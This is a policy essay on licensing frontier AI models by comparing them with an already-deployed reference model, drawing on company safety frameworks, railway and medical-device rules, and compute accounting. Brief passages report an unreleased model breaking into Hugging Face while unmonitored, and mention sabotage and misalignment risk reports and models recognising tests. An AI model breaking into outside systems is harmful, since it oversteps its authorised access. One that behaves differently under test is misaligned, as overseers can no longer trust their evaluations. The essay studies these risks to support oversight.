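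That rule may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company was still using the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

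Google DeepMind compares successive versions of a model. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Like Anthropic under its current rule, Google DeepMind decides what counts as material.

Magic, which develops coding models, set a fixed threshold in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. The policy requires a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. METR still listed the policy in December 2025 and noted its heavy emphasis on benchmarks. Leading models passed 50% long ago, so the threshold no longer distinguishes frontier models from weaker ones. It errs toward too much testing, whereas Anthropic's comparison risks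 too little, because the bar for a separate analysis rises each time the company analyses a stronger model.

All these rules determine how much scrutiny a model gets. To decide whether the model is dangerous, the companies compare it with something else, usually a world without recent AI. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and that Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Several of Meta's attack scenarios use as their baseline what would be feasible without frontier AI.

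These baselines prevent an applicant from misusing the comparison with R. Suppose R gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and A would give them the same help. R's presence on the market does not make A less dangerous by OpenAI's measure, because neither model existed in 2021.

Meta has moved in the same direction. It used to define its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a developer could deny that by pointing to a rival's model that would work just as well. In version 2 of its framework, a model is high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack. Meta has kept the older wording only in the definition of its highest category.

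### Four comparisons in practice

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 model in intelligence.

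The May argument is better than the April one because it includes a specific reference model, but it concerns general intelligence rather than any particular dangerous ability. Also, the stronger model, o3, was not yet deployed when GPT-4.1 came out. OpenAI released it two days later, on April 16. Until then, OpenAI could compare the two models internally, but outsiders had no released version of o3 to study.

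Anthropic gave a more careful argument for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the system card for Claude Opus 4, it explained that the new model met neither condition of the fourfold trigger. It ran safety evaluations anyway, published the results and kept the same level of safeguards. These conditions are about as favourable as a comparison can have, since one company had built both models, the releases were only about eleven weeks apart and the new model was available for testing. Of the four invented models, A is closest to this case, but its developer has to explain a thirteen-month gap and has no results yet.

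In February 2026, a comparison led to more scrutiny of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. It judged that Opus 4.6 was still below its policy's threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have made an analysis of misalignment risks compulsory. But Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Because of its earlier promise, it published a sabotage report without having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

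A good argument for comparative rules in general is that it can be much easier to tell that one model is more capable than another than to tell whether either has crossed a threshold that nobody can measure well. A licensing body could likewise require a full assessment of any model that clearly exceeds the last one assessed, even if the applicant believes the new model is below every danger threshold.

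The fourth example concerns how models behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It supports the claim with four kinds of evidence:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models;
- experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial;
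- an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question;
- an alignment assessment of the models themselves.

The comparison with earlier models is only one part of this case, and the limitations Anthropic lists in the report include two that could weaken it. Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Models may also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make the good behaviour of earlier models less reassuring.

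Before training, A's developer could offer versions of the first three kinds of evidence based on its training plan instead of a training record, but it could not offer the fourth. Anthropic judges from the evidence about its training processes only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and it was describing training that had already taken place.

### Comparisons before training are rare

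All four examples concern finished models. The table shows when each company's rule applies.

| Company and version | Compared with | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 | A reference class of its own and others' models | Planning, then throughout development | Guides the choice of tests and safeguards |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | The last model it fully assessed | As compute or improvements accumulated | Comprehensive assessment |
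| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | At release, or within 30 days for internal models | Separate analysis between Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Risks that existing safeguards reports address | For a new or updated deployment | Brings the model under the framework |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Earlier versions of the same model | Before external release | Further risk assessment |
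| Magic (2024) | A fixed benchmark score | After training | Dangerous-capability evaluations |

Only Meta's rule requires a comparison at the planning stage, and Meta does not use it to skip later tests. According to METR, companies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment. A company that doesn't have to justify its plans to anyone else has little reason to publish an argument about a model it hasn't trained yet, so companies may be making more of these comparisons privately. But a licensing body that asks for a comparison before training will find few public examples to follow.

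An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows the risk of underestimating a model's abilities. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have exposed that mistake earlier.

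OpenAI responded with another comparative rule, which now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its own models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the compute required. This extra compute gives OpenAI a strong incentive to classify a model as weaker than Sol. The rule will only work if OpenAI keeps measuring models that it expects to be weaker, because a model can pass Sol's level partway through training.

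In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The proposal would bring scrutiny forward into training, but someone would still have to decide which runs count as "frontier", and for a model like A that would mean comparing it with existing systems.

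Anthropic has used a forecast to reach a more cautious conclusion than its tests supported. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and either observed or expected progress can meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. A reviewer should keep this distinction in mind, because even if A is no more capable than R, its developer may be using A to build a system that is more capable than R.

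Pachocki has also proposed setting limits in advance. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomes the work on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A fixed limit still has the advantage that, unlike any comparison with a deployed model, it does not rise when a competitor releases a stronger model.

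## Choosing the reference model

An applicant has to name a reference model before it can compare compute, data or anything else. It needs a model whose risk somebody has already examined and accepted, under conditions that the planned model will share, because a comparison can only extend an existing judgement to the planned model. The most capable model on the market may be tempting because it sets the highest limit, but it is suitable only if it meets this requirement.

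### One version, with its safeguards

The name "R" may cover several versions. R's developer might offer one to the public and another, which refuses fewer requests, to vetted security firms, while its own researchers use a third without safeguards. The developer might also have updated all of them since December 2025. In the EU code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues specify that "model" means a single version when a developer compares models. Elsewhere in the code, the word usually covers all the versions that together create a risk.

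Without this rule, an applicant could take a high score from one version and a clean record from another. Suppose the security firms' version of R completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while the public version refuses many of them and completes 20. A developer plans a public model that will complete 50, which is fewer than the security firms' version completes but far more than the public can get from R today.

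An application should therefore give the version's name and date, its tools, its users and its safeguards, and identify the assessment that covered it.

### Why "deployed" does not mean "safe"

Suppose that by January 2027 R has been in use for thirteen months without a serious incident. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If serious incidents occur at random at a steady rate, thirteen months without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 2.8 a year. A model that causes one serious incident every two years on average would more likely than not have a clean record after thirteen months.

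The rate may not be steady either. Perhaps nobody with both the skill and the desire to attack a power grid has tried to use R yet. If so, R's record reflects who has used it so far, and could change as soon as a capable attacker starts using it.

Formal testing helps, but testers can miss abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), uses this case to illustrate how hard it is for a company to assess even its own model. The release is also weak evidence of how safe the model would be without those safeguards.

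R's assessors could only use the prompts, software tools and attack methods available in December 2025. A reviewer can ask the applicant to test R again with current ones. If R then scores higher, A will look weaker by comparison, but R will look more dangerous. To use the new score, the applicant has to show that R's risk is still acceptable at that score.

### What European railways ask of a reference system

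Railway regulators have for years accepted safety comparisons that meet written conditions. Under the European Union's (2013) regulation on assessing railway risks, a company planning a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body must assess the work in every case.

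A reference system has to meet four requirements:

- it has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country that will use the new system;
- it has similar functions and interfaces;
- it operates under similar conditions;
- its physical environment is similar.

If the reference system meets these requirements, the company can treat the risks from the hazards that system covers as acceptable. Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company has to show that the new one is at least as safe, using a second reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it has to add safety measures for the differences.

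AI regulators could borrow this treatment of differences. To save some work, A's developer might rely on R for the hazards the two models share, then fully assess whatever is new, such as an added tool or a changed training method.

The requirement that a reference would "still qualify" is also useful. R passed an assessment in December 2025, but regulators' knowledge of AI risks and the standard they apply may have changed by January 2027. A reviewer should ask whether R would pass if its developer applied for approval now.

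"Proven in use" is harder to satisfy for AI than for trains. French rail operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year to EPSF, the national rail safety authority, according to its discussion note *Artificial intelligence* (2023). EPSF sorts the reports by type, which helps its analysts learn from them. For R, a reviewer could request the nearest equivalent, such as records of misuse, near misses and closed accounts.

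EPSF also explains that explicit risk assessment is especially useful for disruptive innovations, because no similar system exists to compare them with. Railways increasingly use this method as new technologies arrive. EPSF's reasoning doesn't depend on expertise in machine learning, which the authority admits it lacks.

France also has a broader principle known as GAMAB, for "globalement au moins aussi bon" ("globally at least as good"), or GAME, where the last word is "equivalent". *Mixing mainline and urban systems* (Boucault, 2018) explains that every new guided transport system must offer an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. Designers have some freedom in how they achieve this. For example, if a tram driver cannot see far ahead in an old city centre, designers can lower the speed limit, install signals, or add a system that controls the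 tram's speed.

EPSF notes that when a company demonstrates safety explicitly, it checks each hazard against its own limit, which depends on how severe an accident could be. AI regulators should do the same, even though the word "globally" might suggest that a designer can make up for one risk by reducing another. Better protection of users' privacy does not make up for more help with biological weapons.

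GAMAB becomes stricter as transport improves, because each safer system raises the standard for the next. In contrast, a rule that a model must not exceed the deployed frontier loosens as the frontier becomes more capable. On a related point, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

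### Substantial equivalence in American medicine

American medical device law has a much looser test for a reference. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioned, section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer sell a new device if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety.

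At the time of the review, about a third of the devices entering the market used this route, and most of the rest needed no review. Only about 1% went through premarket approval, a more demanding process for high-risk devices in which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

The original predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, when Congress created the system. Expert panels considered the risks of each type of device, but nobody systematically assessed the individual products. Later devices could serve as predicates for newer ones. A finding of equivalence therefore meant that a device was as safe as its predicate, whether or not anyone had shown the predicate to be safe.

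The FDA also rarely rejected a claim of equivalence. About 15% of the higher-risk submissions it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved devices with new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those devices substantially equivalent.

In July 2008, the FDA used this process to clear the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

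RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes two faults in the comparison. The ASR XL relied on a "split predicate", meaning that three of its features each resembled an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. The chain also led back to three hip implants from before 1976, long out of use because so many patients needed repeat surgery. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the high failure rate was evident in the Australian registry after nine months.

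Congress had meant implants of this kind to go through premarket approval. A temporary allowance let them use 510(k) instead, and it was still in force in December 2012. AI regulators should remember this when writing transitional rules. Appendix 2 of the EU code sets no end date for its exemption of reference models from before July 2025.

### Evidence for and against the device system

Two large studies suggest that a poorly chosen predicate passes risk on to the new device. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had been recalled by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were about nine percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves. Recalls were also somewhat more common among devices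 that cited more predicates.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covered only the most serious recalls, where a device is likely to cause death or serious harm. Devices whose predicates had such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one. Neither study proves that the choice of predicate caused the recalls, because some types of device may simply be harder to make safely. A reviewer would still be unwise to accept an AI reference model with a history of serious incidents.

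American law gives the FDA limited power to reject such a predicate. A device stops being eligible if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, but a voluntary withdrawal by the manufacturer is not enough. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance, recommends something stricter. Manufacturers should prefer predicates that:

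- went through the process with well-established test methods;
- meet or exceed expectations for safety and performance;
- have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use;
- have had no recall because of their design.

An FDA agenda lists the guidance as "under construction", and in any case it would not be binding.

The FDA had earlier considered discouraging predicate devices more than ten years old, but it dropped age as the main test in response to public comments. An old implant may have years of data, whereas newer software may be better protected against cyberattacks. Applicants face the same choice with AI models. An older model has a longer record, but a newer one has probably been assessed better. I would give more weight to the assessment, since even a few years of ordinary use may reveal little about rare attacks.

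The 510(k) system also has a reasonable defence. The Institute of Medicine did not believe that unsafe devices had created a public-health crisis, and thought that long clinical use gave some confidence in older devices. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, devices cleared under 510(k) had a 12.6% chance of recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% for devices with premarket approval. This doesn't show that 510(k) is the better test, because devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with.

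The 510(k) process probably helps new firms and products reach the market. *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (Medical Xpress, 2023) quotes Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study of 35,176 devices, as saying that the process "energizes innovation and competition". She also wanted more guidance on some kinds of submission. The Institute of Medicine found too little information to tell whether the process helps or hinders innovation. It recommended replacing 510(k) because a process based on equivalence to any previously cleared device could not become a reliable test of safety.

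The defence would be weaker for AI. A faulty hip implant harms the patients who receive it, and registries can count the failures and warn others. The worst AI accident might harm many people before anyone had recorded a failure.

### How chains of comparisons drift

A chain of comparisons can allow a large total increase in capability even if each comparison is honest. Suppose R completes 50 of 100 attack tasks, and a regulator treats an increase of up to 3% as minor. Each new model is compared with the one before it, starting with R. If every model improves by the full 3%, the total increase after ten comparisons is 34% (1.03^10 = 1.34), and the latest model completes 67 tasks. After 24 comparisons, capability has doubled, although no reviewer has approved an increase of more than 3%.

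If all ten developers had compared their models with R itself, none could have exceeded 51.5 tasks. The drift comes from changing the reference model each time.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg studied this kind of drift in medical devices in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023). They traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including operating tables, balloon syringes and surgical gauze. They think laboratory and other non-clinical tests usually control the risk from small changes but may not be enough when the changes accumulate. They propose using a change of product category as a warning sign. An AI regulator could watch for a change in what a model does, for instance from answering questions to operating a computer.

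California's SB 1047 allowed an exempt model to serve as the reference for another model. Each exempt model had to score below its reference, so scores on the relevant benchmarks could only fall along a chain of such models. Only abilities that the benchmarks missed could have increased.

The EU code disregards minor increases in capability that do not materially increase risk, so a 3% rise might be acceptable. However, the code appears to bar developers from using a model that was itself cleared by comparison as the reference for the next one. Apart from the older models, a reference must have completed the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues describe the steps that a "similarly safe or safer" model can skip as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, so the natural reading is that such a model cannot become a reference until its developer has completed those parts.

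The code doesn't explicitly say that a model with reduced duties cannot serve as a reference. A developer could argue that such a model qualifies because it has completed every part of the assessment that applied to it. The EU's AI Office could settle the matter by confirming that these models do not qualify.

As another protection, European rail law requires a company deciding whether a change is significant to take into account all recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. Similarly, Meta measures added compute from the last version with a full report.

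The simplest rule for a licensing body would be to require every comparison to go back to a model with its own full assessment. The body should also keep a public record of which model each applicant used. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 implants through 771 links, but sometimes could go no further because the public documents did not name a device's predicates, the earlier devices it was compared with.

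### What the applicant can know

Even a suitable reference model is of little use if the applicant cannot examine it. How much the applicant can learn about the model depends mainly on who built it and whether its weights are public.

| | Applicant's own model | Rival's closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Can test without safeguards | Published results, or tests through the safeguards | Can test without safeguards |
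| Training compute, data and methods | Full records | Whatever the rival publishes | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Safeguards | Full knowledge | Only partly visible | Users can remove them |
| Record of use | Logs and incident reports | Publicly known incidents | Publicly known incidents; no central logs of private use |

A rival's closed model is the hardest to use as a reference. Williams and colleagues point out that a company's published results may be incomplete, may exaggerate performance or may rely on different test methods. Suppose R's developer reports a score of 70 on a hacking test after giving R extra tools and several attempts at each task. B's developer expects B to score 65 with no extra tools and one attempt, but B might score 75 with the same help as R.

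B's developer could test R through the public service, but R's refusals might hide what it can do. The developer also could not see all of R's safeguards, because some take effect before release and companies may keep others secret for security or competitive reasons. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations. Similar cooperation would help here, but an applicant cannot count on it from a rival.

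An open-weight model avoids many of these problems. The applicant can run the same tests on both models and retrain the reference to look for hidden abilities. But because users can remove its safeguards, the reference must be acceptable without them. Its developer cannot see how people use private copies, so a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model.

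### Comparing models through a licensing body

A national or international licensing body could make comparisons that the developers cannot if it held confidential files on both R and B, including test results, training records and details of safeguards. Before B is trained, the body could compare B's plan with R's records. After training, it could run the same tests on both models, with the same tools and number of attempts. It would then tell B's developer, for each risk, whether R is a suitable reference and whether B is within the permitted limit.

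The EU's AI Office already receives Model Reports under rules that protect confidential information. But files from different companies may contain results from different tests, so a body that holds them would also have to set common tests or have access to the models.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal R's confidential score. If B's developer could submit a series of hypothetical plans and learn whether each one's expected score was above R's, seven answers would be enough to find R's exact score on a whole-number scale from 0 to 100. The body should therefore limit repeat applications and require each application to describe a real training plan.

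R's developer may also object to helping a rival. Medical device makers already face a similar situation. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci Si, relied on a chain that included devices from Ethicon and several other companies. An AI licensing body could require developers, as a condition of approval, to let it use a model's confidential file in later comparisons without showing the file to anyone else.

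### R as a reference for A and for B

The table applies these tests to R.

| Test | R as a reference for A | R as a reference for B |
|---|---|---|
| R has had its own full assessment | Yes | Yes, but for a closed release |
| R would still pass today | Needs new tests with current tools | Needs the same tests |
| Similar functions | Yes, if A gains no important new tools or uses | Not yet clear |
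| Similar release and safeguards | Yes, if A keeps R's safeguards and access rules | No |
| Applicant can see enough of R | Yes | No, unless a licensing body makes the comparison |

A deployed model is a good reference for a planned one if it passes up-to-date tests. The planned model's developer should name the version of the reference model that went through the full assessment. If the developer has changed the reference model since then, it needs to show that the assessment still covers the version it is using. It should also compare the two models separately for each risk.

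R is a poor reference for B because the assessors accepted R only as a closed model. R would still be a poor reference if a licensing body solved the problem of confidential information. The comparison could work for a particular risk if R's file showed that R was acceptable without its safeguards and the assessors had considered the effects of letting anyone download it.

B's developer might use two references, R for capability and an older, weaker open-weight model for the method of release. That would repeat the ASR XL's split predicate. R's assessment would not cover open weights, and the older model's record would not cover R's capability, so neither would show that an open-weight model as capable as R is safe.

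## Comparing training compute

Once an applicant has a suitable reference model, training compute is the easiest thing to compare, because developers have to plan it before they can reserve chips. A's developer plans to use a fifth of R's compute, and B's developer plans to match it. To interpret these figures, a reviewer needs to know what each developer counted and how much training methods have improved since R was trained.

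### Counting compute from a plan

A developer can estimate pretraining compute from the model's number of parameters (also called weights) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. For each token, the chips perform about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total number of operations is therefore about 6 x parameters x training tokens.

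Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Suppose R has 400 billion active parameters, its developer pretrained it on 20.8 trillion tokens, and the rest of its training was small enough to ignore. Then R's compute is 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (2.08 x 10^13), or about 5 x 10^25 FLOP.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) call this kind of estimate "architecture-based" and also describe a "hardware-based" estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 16,000 chips need about 90 days to train R.

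A reviewer should ask for both estimates. If A's plan calls for 10^25 FLOP but its developer has reserved 16,000 of these chips for 90 days, the developer has to explain how it will use the other four-fifths of that capacity.

The hardware estimate also depends on the number format, since chips work faster with less precise numbers. A comment by Vladimir Nesov on backslashN's post shows how large an outsider's error can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 x 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and about 50,000 chips. After Anthropic gave a lower figure, Nesov changed the guess to 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 chips. That is half as many chips, each running at about half the speed, so the new guess implies about a quarter of the operations.

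### What an applicant can leave out

The formula covers only pretraining, so an applicant that counts nothing else can make a plan look smaller than it is. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes another six. Suppose B has 400 billion active parameters and its developer plans 15.4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 4 trillion tokens of attempts. Pretraining takes 3.7 x 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1.3 x 10^25, for the same total as R. If the application gave only the pretraining figure, B would appear to use a quarter less compute than R.

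Synthetic data, or training text written by another model, also takes compute. Generating 5 trillion tokens with R for A's training would take 4 x 10^24 FLOP and raise A's total to 1.4 x 10^25, past the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The EU's guidelines count this compute along with pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An applicant should state which rule it followed and count R's compute the same way.

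A developer might also start from an existing model and report only the compute it adds. Suppose it takes an open-weight model that used 5 x 10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 10^25. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This modification uses a fifth, so the company would probably not take on those duties. But the finished model took 6 x 10^25 FLOP in total, which is more than R, and a comparison of capabilities has to use that total.

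Discarded runs are harder to classify. If a run fails and the developer restarts from scratch, the failed run contributes nothing to the finished weights, and counting it would overstate the model's training compute. However, developers learn from failed runs and small experiments how to train the next model better, so an applicant should list this compute separately. A developer that spent 10^25 FLOP on experiments before training A has probably found better methods than it used for R.

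### Why the same compute buys more each year

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let later models reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's old fourfold trigger was based on effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for this progress. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a model trained with raw compute C, t years after R, has an effective compute of C x g^t.

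Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Because benchmarks go out of date quickly, they first put 179 models on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

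They then assumed that capability equals k ln F + b, where F is training compute. The slope k measures how much a developer gains by using more compute with an unchanged recipe (the same algorithms and data), and b measures the quality of the recipe. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that shared a recipe. They had enough data for three families, all generations of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six, or e^(0.297/0.168), each year.

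They left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, because the compute spent on the stronger model contributes to what a distilled model can do. A reviewer has to account for this too. If A learns from text that R generated, A may be more capable than its own compute would suggest, even if its developer has counted the compute used to generate the text.

### How uncertain the sixfold figure is

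The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models, four from each of three Llama families. The first Llama family implies a fivefold gain a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

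Other estimates are mostly lower. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found gains of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over about a decade, or 2.2-fold a year. An earlier estimate of 22,000-fold works out to 2.7-fold a year. These averages include years before reasoning models, so they may understate recent progress.

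The same paper questions whether there is a single rate of progress. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones, and for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain over the decade might be only twentyfold. Progress is also uneven over time. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer, the design used in today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A yearly average could therefore be far too high for a quiet year and far too low for a year with a breakthrough.

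Ho and colleagues assumed the rate is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. Their sixfold figure is a reasonable starting point for a reviewer who knows nothing about the applicant's methods, but it is too uncertain to decide a close case.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan gave more direct evidence when he said that most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

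The disclosure covers only "most" models, so there may be exceptions. Nesov points out that Fable and Mythos could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. So an applicant can't cite the disclosure as proof that the strongest Claude model came from a small training run.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, similarly attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP if AI research keeps becoming more productive. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. This is another reason to ask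 about an applicant's experiments as well as its final run.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could bring more capable and riskier models below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics also worried that the threshold would encourage companies to stay just under it, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If Kaplan is right, a leading company may give up very little by doing so. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

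Epoch AI, a research group, points out the opposite problem. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models, so regulators must either handle the larger number or raise the threshold. Both arguments can be right because they concern different aims. A threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to pick out the few largest, but it has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability. The comparison with R has the second aim, because R's capability doesn't change.

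### What this means for A and B

R came out thirteen months before A and B are due, but the comparison depends on how much newer their training methods are. The table assumes they are one year newer. For three rates of progress, it gives each plan's effective compute as a multiple of R's, and the most raw compute a new model could use without exceeding R's effective compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | A with R's recipe | A with current methods | B with current methods | Raw compute that matches R |
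|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 8.3 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Tenfold | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 5 x 10^24 FLOP |

B's developer could truthfully state that B uses no more compute than R, but at any of these rates, B would still have several times R's effective compute. The developer's compute argument works only if methods have hardly improved in a year.

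Whether A exceeds R in effective compute depends on which recipe its developer uses. If the developer reuses R's recipe unchanged, A has a fifth of R's effective compute, however fast methods are improving. If the developer uses current methods and progress is sixfold a year, A has slightly more than R. At this pace, small differences in timing also matter. If A's methods were thirteen months newer than R's instead of twelve, the gain would be nearly sevenfold and A would have 1.4 times R's effective compute.

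These ratios exaggerate the difference in capability, because capability grows with the logarithm of compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. With a frozen recipe, A would be 0.27 units below R, or about half a year of frontier progress. With current methods and sixfold growth, A would be only 0.03 units above R, or about three weeks, and B would be 0.30 units above R, or six to seven months. So A with current methods would be roughly as capable as R overall, despite using a fifth of the compute.

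A promise to freeze the recipe would greatly strengthen the case of A's developer, and a reviewer who relies on it should make it a condition of approval. The reviewer should also ask why the developer would train a new model with year-old methods. If the developer plans to sell A as an equal of R at a lower price, it probably doesn't intend to keep A far below R.

### How far compute has to fall

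The table leads to a simple rule. Raw compute has to fall by at least the gain in efficiency since the reference model, with a safety margin on top:

planned compute ≤ reference compute / (g^t x m)

If the margin m is 2 and efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model planned a year after R can use at most 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of R's compute. With threefold growth, the limit rises to 8.3 x 10^24 FLOP. A's planned 10^25 FLOP exceeds both limits, so A would need a frozen recipe or a smaller training run.

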